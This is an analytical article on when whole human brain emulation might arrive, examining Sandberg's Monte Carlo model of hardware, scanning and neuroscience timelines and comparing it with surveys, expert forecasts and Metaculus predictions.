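The hardware date is the first year in which the computing budget buys enough computing to run one emulation at the speed of a real brain. It depends on the level of detail, the budget and the price of computing. The model draws the level of detail at random from around level 5 of the 2008 roadmap, which includes ion channels and electrical currents, with a spread of one level. It draws the budget from between $1 million and $1 billion, with $1 million to $10 million as likely as $100 million to $1 billion.

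Sandberg projected future computing prices from historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. For each run, he drew a random sample of their data points, so that some counted twice and others not at all, and fitted an S-shaped curve to it. Computing power per dollar rises along the curve and eventually levels off.

The model then picks a year between 2014 and 2044 for the start of serious work on scanning whole brains. Scanning takes ten years on average, roughly as long as the Human Genome Project, with a standard deviation of ten. A normal distribution with those values gives a negative duration about 16% of the time, and the model drops the minus sign. Neuroscience work starts in the same year, but its duration has a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg considered it the hardest part to estimate, because researchers will not know which past projects it resembles until they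 are well into it.

### One run worked by hand

The table below shows one possible draw. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses a steady price trend instead of the S-shaped curve. A dollar buys ten times as much computing every 6.4 years, which is the more cautious of two price trends in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap.

| Quantity | Value drawn | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Level 5 | 10²² operations a second |
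| Computing budget | $100 million | Each dollar must buy 10¹⁴ operations a second |
| Price trend | Tenfold every 6.4 years | Hardware ready in 2055 |
| Start of research | 12 years after 2014 | 2026 |
| Scanning | 14 years | Scanning ready in 2040 |
| Neuroscience | 21 years | Neuroscience ready in 2047 |
| Arrival | Latest of the three dates | 2055 |

On that trend, $1 million would buy 10²² operations a second in 2068. A budget of $100 million would buy the same computing power about 13 years earlier, in 2055, because the cost would have two fewer tenfold drops to go through. Faster progress in scanning or neuroscience would not change the date in this run, because the builders would still be waiting for a computer they could afford.

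The level of detail affects the arrival date most. Level 6, which adds the chemistry inside the cell, needs a thousand times as much computing as level 5 and would move the hardware date to 2074. Level 4 needs a ten-thousandth as much as level 5, so the hardware would be ready by about 2030. The neuroscience would then be ready last, and the emulation would come in 2047.

### The results of 100,000 runs

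Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Among the runs that produced an emulation, the median date was 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. The chance of arrival before 2040 was 2.4%. Hardware was the last obstacle in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

In 20% of runs, computing power levelled off too soon and no emulation arrived. The median date of 2064 excludes these runs. Counting them as failures lowers the chance of an emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%, and the chance by 2080 from 75% to 60%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a 50% probability by 2064 without mentioning the exclusion, and credits the estimate to the 2008 roadmap, which contains no such number.

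Sandberg warned against treating the 20% as a serious estimate of the chance of failure. The figure covers only hardware failures. The model assumes that a scan can capture everything relevant and that somebody will eventually learn to interpret it, so no run fails for those reasons.

### How the price curve changes the answer

Earlier versions of the model used older price data, collected by the economist William Nordhaus in 2001. Sandberg also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a plain exponential, which never levels off.

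| Computing prices | Median arrival | Middle half | Never, for want of hardware | Hardware is the last obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, S-shaped | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | 56% |
| Nordhaus, S-shaped | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | 32% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Most runs |

Counting from 2014, the predicted wait is about 50 years with the main curve and about 100 with the exponential. The two versions treat brains and scanning identically, so the difference comes from how Sandberg extrapolated computing prices. Each version also understates the uncertainty. The middle half of the results spans 27 or 28 years in all three cases, yet for the main version it ends 21 years before the exponential's begins.

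The Nordhaus version has the earliest median but is in one way the most pessimistic, because emulation never arrives in 51% of its runs. Its curves tend to level off sooner, so many runs that might have succeeded late fail instead, and the median excludes them. When failed runs are counted, this version gives a 37% chance of an emulation by 2074, while the main version gives 40% by 2064.

Hanson objected to this version on his blog, Overcoming Bias, where he quoted its 2059 median. An S-shaped curve means that the cost of computing reaches a floor and stays there forever, and the curves he saw approached that floor by about 2040. He found it "crazy implausible" that brains grown in wombs from floppy proteins would remain cheaper for eons than anything a factory could make. He also pointed out that a budget that never grows implies an end to economic growth.

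He was right about "never", but growing budgets would have less effect on the arrival dates. A budget growing by 2% a year would take about 350 years to cover a computer that was initially a thousand times too expensive. With such growth, many failed runs would eventually succeed, but few would do so this century.

A commenter under the post replied that the floor need not apply to artificial computing in general. Using a protein may always take fewer resources than calculating what it does, even if computers can do the brain's work another way. This is a good defence of a floor for emulations that simulate individual proteins, but most runs in the model draw a coarser level of detail that doesn't require simulating proteins.

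Removing the floor by replacing the S-shaped curve with a plain exponential moved the median arrival date half a century later, because the exponential also rises more slowly. A plain exponential has a single growth rate, so fitting it to the whole historical record gives the long-run average and largely misses the acceleration after 2000. An S-shaped curve can follow that acceleration before levelling off.

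Suppose an emulation needs computing to become a million times cheaper, which takes about 20 halvings of the price. If the price halves every 18 months, the full drop takes 30 years, and it doesn't matter if progress stops in year 35. If the price halves every four years and never stops falling, the same drop takes 80 years.

The exponential version is therefore a poor test of Hanson's objection, because it changes the speed of progress as well as removing the floor. A fairer test would start from the recent rate of progress and let it slow without stopping. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested treating the future growth rate as another random quantity. A reply, evidently Sandberg's, says he had tried curves with bends in them, but that future bends could go in any direction without worsening the fit to past data. He considered asking experts for the upper limits of computing instead,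 but was unsure how far to trust them.

The switch to Koh and Magee's data already weakened the objection, because their curves level off much later. But the ceilings now vary absurdly widely. In the middle 90% of scenarios, a dollar in 2100 buys between 1.3 × 10⁹ and 3 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second. The higher figure exceeds what 300 kilograms of matter could compute under any design, according to a physical limit that Sandberg cites.

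### How many emulations a million dollars would buy

For each run, Sandberg also calculated how many emulations $1 million of computing could support when the first one arrived. He thought emulations would begin to compete economically with people at about one emulation per million dollars. If hardware is the last obstacle, the number is always between a thousandth and one, because the project's budget, which is between $1 million and $1 billion, has only just become enough for a single emulation.

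If neuroscience is the last part to be ready, computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime. Suppose the neuroscience in the worked example took 41 years instead of 21. The emulation would arrive in 2067, about 12 years after the hardware was ready. Computing would by then cost about a seventieth as much, so the $100 million needed to run one emulation in 2055 could run about 70.

The densest half of Sandberg's results lies mostly below a thousand emulations per million dollars, but a quarter of all results exceed several billion and a tenth exceed 10¹⁶. At 10¹⁶, one dollar would run more emulated people than there are people alive today. These extremes occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after computing has been getting cheaper for decades. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

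The transition could be short if computing is already cheap when the first emulation arrives. If one emulation needs a $1 billion computer, testing a hundred candidate learning rules at once takes $100 billion of hardware. If a $1 million computer can run a thousand emulations, the same test costs $100,000.

In the model, the neuroscience is finished once researchers can turn a scan into a runnable emulation, even if the emulation's rules for plasticity are wrong. If repairs required new measurements on living neurons, cheap computing would not replace them.

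Which obstacle is last also affects how much practice the builders have had. Like Hanson, Sandberg expects plenty of warning if hardware is last and a sudden breakthrough if neuroscience is. If hardware came last, builders could have practised on smaller animals, but they would have to repair the human emulation on a scarce and expensive computer. On the 6.4-year trend, the computer's cost would take 19 years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million. If neuroscience came last, builders would have plenty of computing but perhaps little experience of repairing emulations, so a short transition is plausible but not assured.

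If scanning is the last of the required technologies to mature, developers may make many emulations from a few scanned brains. They could repair the emulations of those few brains quickly and still not know whether the method worked on other people's brains.

### What the model leaves out

The model stops when a working emulation becomes possible and does not include the correction of defects. It also leaves out competition, and a run keeps the same budget even if early results attract investors or a rival appears. The model sets no budget for scanning, although Schons's figure of $100 billion for the first human wiring map is a hundred times the most any project in the model can spend on computing.

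Sandberg listed several other gaps in the model. It gives scanning and neuroscience only a shared starting year, although better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience and better neuroscience would improve scanning. It also requires the emulation to run at normal speed. A project that accepted 1/120 of that speed, the pace of the Fudan simulation, would need only 1/120 of the computing power and could start about 13 years earlier on the trend in the worked example. A defective emulation might well start out this slow, and researchers would then have to wait years for a computer fast enough to run long tests on it.

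The model also ignores the cost of electricity. In most runs the emulation uses far more power than a brain, and in some more than the world's electricity production in 2010. Computers would have to become far more efficient, but beyond about 2050 the efficiency trend is limited by the minimum heat that a conventional computer must release each time it erases a bit. At level 6, erasing one bit per operation would release at least 29 kilowatts of heat at room temperature.

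Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, criticizes forecasts like this one more broadly. Emulation depends on a network of technologies, and most forecasts consider only a fraction of them. A slow technology among those left out could delay everything else, and it may not be obvious which one it is.

When a model takes the date of the last technology to be ready, adding required technologies can delay arrival considerably. If each technology independently has a 90% chance of being ready by 2064, the chance that all are ready by then is 73% with three technologies and 35% with ten. Real technologies tend to advance together, which would reduce the effect, but adding a requirement can never make the date earlier.

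Alstott also found that noisy forecasts can identify a bottleneck. If researchers expect one technology in 2045 and another in 2070, and each forecast has a standard deviation of ten years, the second still has about a 96% chance of arriving later. Funders could therefore start work on the second technology early without knowing when it would be finished. Likewise, if long-term recordings of plasticity are likely to be the slowest part of making an emulation dependable, biologists could begin collecting them before anyone has an emulation to repair.

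### The 2014 inputs today

Sandberg left memory out of his model because he expected it to be sufficient many years before processing power was. But Zanichelli and colleagues now identify memory and the links between chips as the main hardware limits on emulating mammalian brains.

| Input | In the 2014 model | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for electrically detailed neurons | 10²² operations a second | About 1.4 × 10¹⁹, with five compartments per neuron |
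| Main hardware limit | Processing | Memory and links between chips |
| Largest computing budget | $1 billion | At least $17 billion of chips in one data centre |
| Start of work on whole-brain scanning | 2014 to 2044 | Mouse programme began in 2023 |
| Cost of the first human scan | Not included | About $100 billion at today's prices |

The computing requirement is lower partly because it assumes less detail than the 2008 roadmap, which allowed for about 10,000 compartments per neuron at level 5. If five compartments are enough, a rich project may already be able to afford the hardware. The research group Epoch AI gives a 2025 price of $26,000 for an H100 chip in *Chip performance per dollar*. At that price, the 10,000 to 40,000 chips that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates for one human emulation would cost about $260 million to $1 billion, almost entirely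 within the model's range of budgets.

The largest known AI data centre has also cost far more than that range allows for a computer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts its capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. That many H100s would cost $39 billion, and the same capacity in Nvidia's newer GB300 chips would cost about $17 billion.

Computing prices have improved more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% per year since 2023, a rate that gives a tenfold gain every 5.8 years. This is close to the cautious trend in the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg's median curve would require a tenfold gain about every four years from now until 2100. Emulations may also benefit less than AI from better chips, because brain models cannot use the tensor cores that perform most AI computation.

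Hardware could still be the last obstacle if emulation needs more detail. Level 6 would take 10²⁵ operations a second by the 2008 estimate, and if the present price trend continues, a $1 billion project could not afford that until about 2064. The match with the model's median is a coincidence.

The assumptions about scanning now look optimistic. If every starting year from 2014 to 2044 was equally likely, the average starting year was 2029, but it moves to 2035 if work on scanning whole human brains has yet to begin in earnest. Counting the US mouse programme as the start would give an average finishing date of 2033, but by then its researchers hope only to be ready to map a whole mouse brain.

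With these changes, scanning or neuroscience would probably be the last obstacle more often than in the 2014 model, and computing would more often be cheap by the time an emulation arrived. If the present price trend continued until 2048, the chips for one five-compartment emulation would cost about $80,000, and $1 million would buy enough for a dozen. Builders could then afford to run many trials at once, though the longest would still take years.

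## Forecasts from surveys and individual researchers

Sandberg's median of 2064 came from price data and random draws. Most other forecasts of human brain emulation are personal judgements, ranging from 2028 to more than a century from now. The range is wide partly because forecasters disagree about how hard the work is, and partly because they are predicting different things, such as a generic brain model, a copy of a particular person or a workforce of cheap emulations.

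### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They emailed researchers who had published on engrams (the physical traces that memories leave in the brain) and people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a computational and systems neuroscience conference. Among those with working addresses, 33 of 273 engram researchers (12.1%) and 279 of 3,830 people from the COSYNE abstracts (7.3%) replied. Only 230 people answered every required question, although the survey offered $75 or $20 for finishing.

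Participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The median answers were:

| | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These ranges show how unsure a typical participant was, not how much participants disagreed. The human dates are also coarse because participants chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, 2150 and 2200. An answer of 2125 could stand for any year from about 2110 to 2137.

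The researchers defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". A defective emulation would fail this standard, but a single success would meet it, even without a long trial or proof that the method works on other brains. The year 2125 therefore falls between the start and the end of the transition, and participants may have placed it at different points. Some complained that the meaning of "emulation" was unclear.

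The survey also covered brains preserved with chemical fixatives and then stored at very low temperatures. Participants estimated the chance that builders with a complete structural map of an animal's preserved brain could in theory make an emulation that reproduced its long-term memories. The median estimate was 40% if the builders had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had detailed recordings from the same animal.

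Builders of a human emulation would be much closer to the 40% case, because nobody can record a whole human brain cell by cell. Yet the median participant also gave even odds of a human emulation by 2125, which is odd. Participants may have expected recording methods to improve, or applied a looser standard when estimating dates. The two medians may also come from different people.

Respondents were sharply divided on an easier question, whether anyone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from a preserved brain. The median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. People who knew more about memory, preservation or modelling did not give significantly different answers. If the pessimists are right, builders could not restore some lost memories from a scan, however many rounds of correction they tried.

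So few people replied that the sample may not represent neuroscientists in general. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasm for emulation probably did not determine who took part. The question about dates did not specify what level of funding or AI progress to assume.

### Schons's dates and budgets

In his 2026 essay, Schons gives earlier dates and attaches a budget to each:

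| Emulation | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or young zebrafish | 2029 to 2034 | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion |
| Generic human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and they apply only if emulation of a small brain succeeds first. The mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten more years, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 more. That delay would move the human date to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His dates for small brains come from dozens of conversations with experts and from guesses guided by technological trends.

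The budget for a human also assumes that scanning will become much cheaper.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* interprets the late 2040s as a date for an emulation that cannot learn, but Schons's essay lists plasticity among the parts any viable emulation must have. The post could still be right about what builders will be able to make by then.

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because builders will have to pool data from many brains. He gives no date for a person-specific emulation, and he considers the flawless transfer of one person's identity even more speculative.

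The Allen Institute's article of May 2026 puts human emulation "a few decades away" and repeats the range of three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish. The article is hardly independent support for these forecasts, because it reports on the survey of the field that Schons led, and the Allen Institute scientist it quotes, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote that survey.

### The earliest and latest dates

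At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed the possibility of uploading a human brain within five years, or by 2028. He thought a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. He also suggested that the transformers used in language models could learn to interpret the brain's structure.

In a passage that Znews published in Vietnamese as *Năm 2040 robot có thể thay thế người thân đã khuất*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects tiny robots to enter living brains in the early 2040s and copy all the data behind a person's memories and personality. He would judge the copy a success if it could convince people who knew the original, though a good simulation might also pass that test.

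Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, judged it most likely that by 2063 someone would emulate a person's brain with their thoughts, memories and skills intact. They were least certain whether engineers could make tiny probes to record from inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive.

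Daniel Eth has since become much more pessimistic. In a comment on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, he put the chance at about 2.5%. The market's probability was 38%, but very little play money was at stake. Eth's main reason is that neurons did not evolve as tidy components. They probably influence one another through many side channels, and modellers would struggle to find and check them all. Each channel they missed would be a hidden fault in the emulation, which would also lengthen the transition.

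Hanson expects emulations to become cheap to make "within perhaps a century" of his 2016 book, and then to displace humans in most jobs. The first emulation could come decades before cheap ones. But he told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the scenario might not happen, and that any future with at least a 1% chance deserved a book.

Dobromir Rahnev, a psychologist who studies perception, is the clearest sceptic of early dates. In an essay for The Conversation, republished by Georgia Tech as *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025), he writes that he would be "shocked" if mind uploading worked within 100 years, though it might within 200. He does not doubt that it will happen eventually, but his standard for success is very demanding. The person must wake in the computer with their memories and awareness intact, and the simulated senses must be accurate enough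 to cause no mental harm.

### Forecasting websites

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 173 people had answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) by October 2025. Their combined estimate was November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. Another 434 people had answered *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), and gave emulation a 1% chance. These forecasters therefore expect other kinds of AI to reach human level first, so AI should be available to help with emulation.

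A smaller group of 41 forecasters estimated that an hour of the first human emulation's experience would cost $7,620 to run. At that price, a trial lasting one simulated year would cost about $67 million. Their range was $138 to $381,000 an hour, so the same trial could cost from $1.2 million to $3.3 billion.

The worm questions come closer to measuring fidelity. In August 2026, the Metaculus estimate for when a digital worm would reproduce the animal's whole range of behaviour with at least 90% accuracy was 2050, down from 2063 ten months earlier, according to a list on Metaculus. Only ten people had answered at the earlier date and fourteen by August, so a few newcomers could have caused the whole change.

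The Metaculus question *By 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists?* (2020) had a probability of 33% in October 2025, about the same as a year earlier. More money might not help much in so short a time. Even assuming that a dedicated research organisation for the worm had funding by 2025, 16 forecasters on another Metaculus question gave only a 25% chance of a model, before 2031, that could predict what every neuron does when one is stimulated.

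### Which disagreements are real

The table below lists the forecasts for humans, roughly from earliest to latest.

| Forecaster | Date | Standard of success | Money, AI and other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIntyre, at Foresight Institute's workshop | By 2028 | An uploaded human brain | Scan costs under $100 million; AI interprets it |
| Kurzweil, in Znews | Early 2040s | A copy that convinces the person's acquaintances | Robots small enough to enter the brain |
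| Schons | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A generic human emulation | Tens of billions of dollars; AI speeds up only some steps |
| Allen Institute | "A few decades away" | A model that behaves for the same reasons as a brain | Unprecedented funding; AI's role left open |
| Eth and colleagues | By 2063 | Thoughts, memories and skills intact | Depends on new brain probes and on cooperation |
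| Metaculus | 2073 | A human brain "emulated in full" | Left to each forecaster |
| Hanson | By about 2116 | Emulations cheap enough to replace most workers | Other AI less than halfway to human level |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2125 | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original's | Left to each participant |
| Rahnev, for Georgia Tech | After 2125 | A person with memories and awareness intact | Plentiful private money; much better AI |

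Several of these forecasts could come true together because they concern different endpoints. Builders might run a generic emulation in 2050, as Schons hopes, and still be unable to preserve a person in 2125, as Rahnev expects. Hanson's cheap workers could arrive forty years after the first emulation, which Metaculus forecasters expect in 2073. Even researchers in the same laboratory might not agree on an endpoint. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

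The forecasts for a mouse emulation are harder to reconcile. Schons expects one in the 2030s, or the 2040s with his allowance for error. The typical neuroscientist in the survey gave a 10% chance of one by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2065. The forecasts differ partly because Schons assumes about $1 billion in funding, while the neuroscientists also had to guess whether anyone would spend it. The survey's standard may also have been stricter. But a gap of roughly twenty to thirty years probably also reflects some disagreement about the science.

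The cost of scanning is also in dispute. McIntyre and Schons both estimate the cost of mapping one human brain's synapses, but McIntyre's figure is a thousandth of what Schons estimates at today's prices. Recent progress makes large savings plausible, though nobody has shown a thousandfold reduction.

Forecasters also disagree about how much AI would speed up emulation. Rahnev expects spectacular improvements in AI over the coming decades but still thinks uploading will take more than a century. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that emulation could be achieved several years after human-level AI. The two views differ mainly on whether the obstacle is a lack of clever research that AI could supply, or something in the biology that would remain hard even for AI.

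### What the gaps between milestones suggest

The gaps between forecast dates may not show how long the transition would take. In the survey, the median date for the mouse is 20 years after the worm's, and the human date is 60 years after the mouse's. Schons's dates for mouse and human are only about 10 to 15 years apart.

Most of that time would be spent raising money, building microscopes and scanning a brain with more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. The gap would limit how long a mouse emulation could take to become dependable only if builders waited for a dependable mouse before emulating a human. In that case, repairing the mouse emulation would take at most about 15 years on Schons's dates and 60 on the survey's. But rival teams might not wait, and a human emulation could take longer to repair than a mouse emulation.

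The survey's gap of 60 years is also an unreliable figure in itself. Because participants rounded their answers, it could be anything from about 40 to 78 years. Subtracting one median from another can mislead too, as in this invented example with three participants:

| | Mouse | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 2045 | 2125 | 80 years |
| Participant B | 2065 | 2075 | 10 years |
| Participant C | 2125 | 2150 | 25 years |
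| Median | 2065 | 2125 | 25 years |

The median dates are 60 years apart, but the median participant expects a gap of 25 years.

The time between generic and person-specific emulation would be more informative, since the second requires solving the problem of individual memories. None of these forecasters dates both. Subtracting Schons's date from Rahnev's gives more than 75 years, but they might disagree just as much about when a generic emulation will arrive.

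Rahnev's essay allows a better comparison because it covers both brain mapping and uploading. He thinks a complete map of the human brain may be possible "in a few decades". If the map came in 2055 and uploading did not work until after 2125, at least 70 years would pass between them. A defective emulation could follow soon after the map, so most of those years might be spent getting from defective to dependable emulation.

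That is the closest any of these forecasts comes to predicting a transition of many decades, but it is weak evidence. Rahnev offers both dates as personal impressions and does not discuss repairs. His endpoint also includes consciousness, but an emulation could pass every agreed test without being conscious.

For another Metaculus question, 52 forecasters estimated how many people would be uploaded in the busiest five-year period if someone emulated a human brain by 2100. Their estimate was 93,700, with a range from 649 to 17 million. Tens of thousands of people would presumably not volunteer for a method that usually failed, so the typical forecaster seems to expect dependable emulation eventually. But the forecasters were not asked how long after the first emulation the busiest period would come.

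### Past forecasts and present interests

People building emulations have generally forecast success too early. In 2009, Henry Markram predicted a simulated human brain within ten years, but it did not appear. In the early 2010s, a researcher who set out to emulate the worm C. elegans expected to finish in two or three years, while a sceptic gave a 90% chance that nobody would succeed by 2015. Nobody did, and there is still no dependable emulation of the worm.

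This record is stronger evidence against McIntyre's five-year estimate than for the later dates, because only short forecasts have had time to fail. A prediction of 2125 could be just as wrong, whether too early or too late. In 2014, Alstott noted that forecasts frequently place emulation within a century, which is far enough away that forecasters will rarely face consequences for being wrong.

Many forecasters would gain if people took emulation seriously. McIntyre's company preserves brains, and people have more reason to pay for preservation if uploading seems near. Schons wants funders to invest in the research he describes. Kendziorra, a co-author of the survey, works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them. This affiliation may have influenced which questions the survey included, but it is less likely to have changed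 the participants' answers.

Forecasters can also misjudge what their colleagues think. In the survey, people's own estimates of whether memories could survive preservation correlated strongly (0.76) with their guesses about everyone else's estimates. Many apparently assumed that others shared their view, but opinion was split. This is a reason for some caution about the Allen Institute's statement that scientists now see human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", although only about a tenth of those surveyed gave emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

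Some of these forecasts can soon be checked. The Metaculus question about a worm emulation that satisfies experts closes in January 2030, and Schons's window for a fly or fish ends in 2034. If a well-funded project has failed to emulate either animal by then, his dates for the mouse and the human will no longer apply, because he made both conditional on that success.
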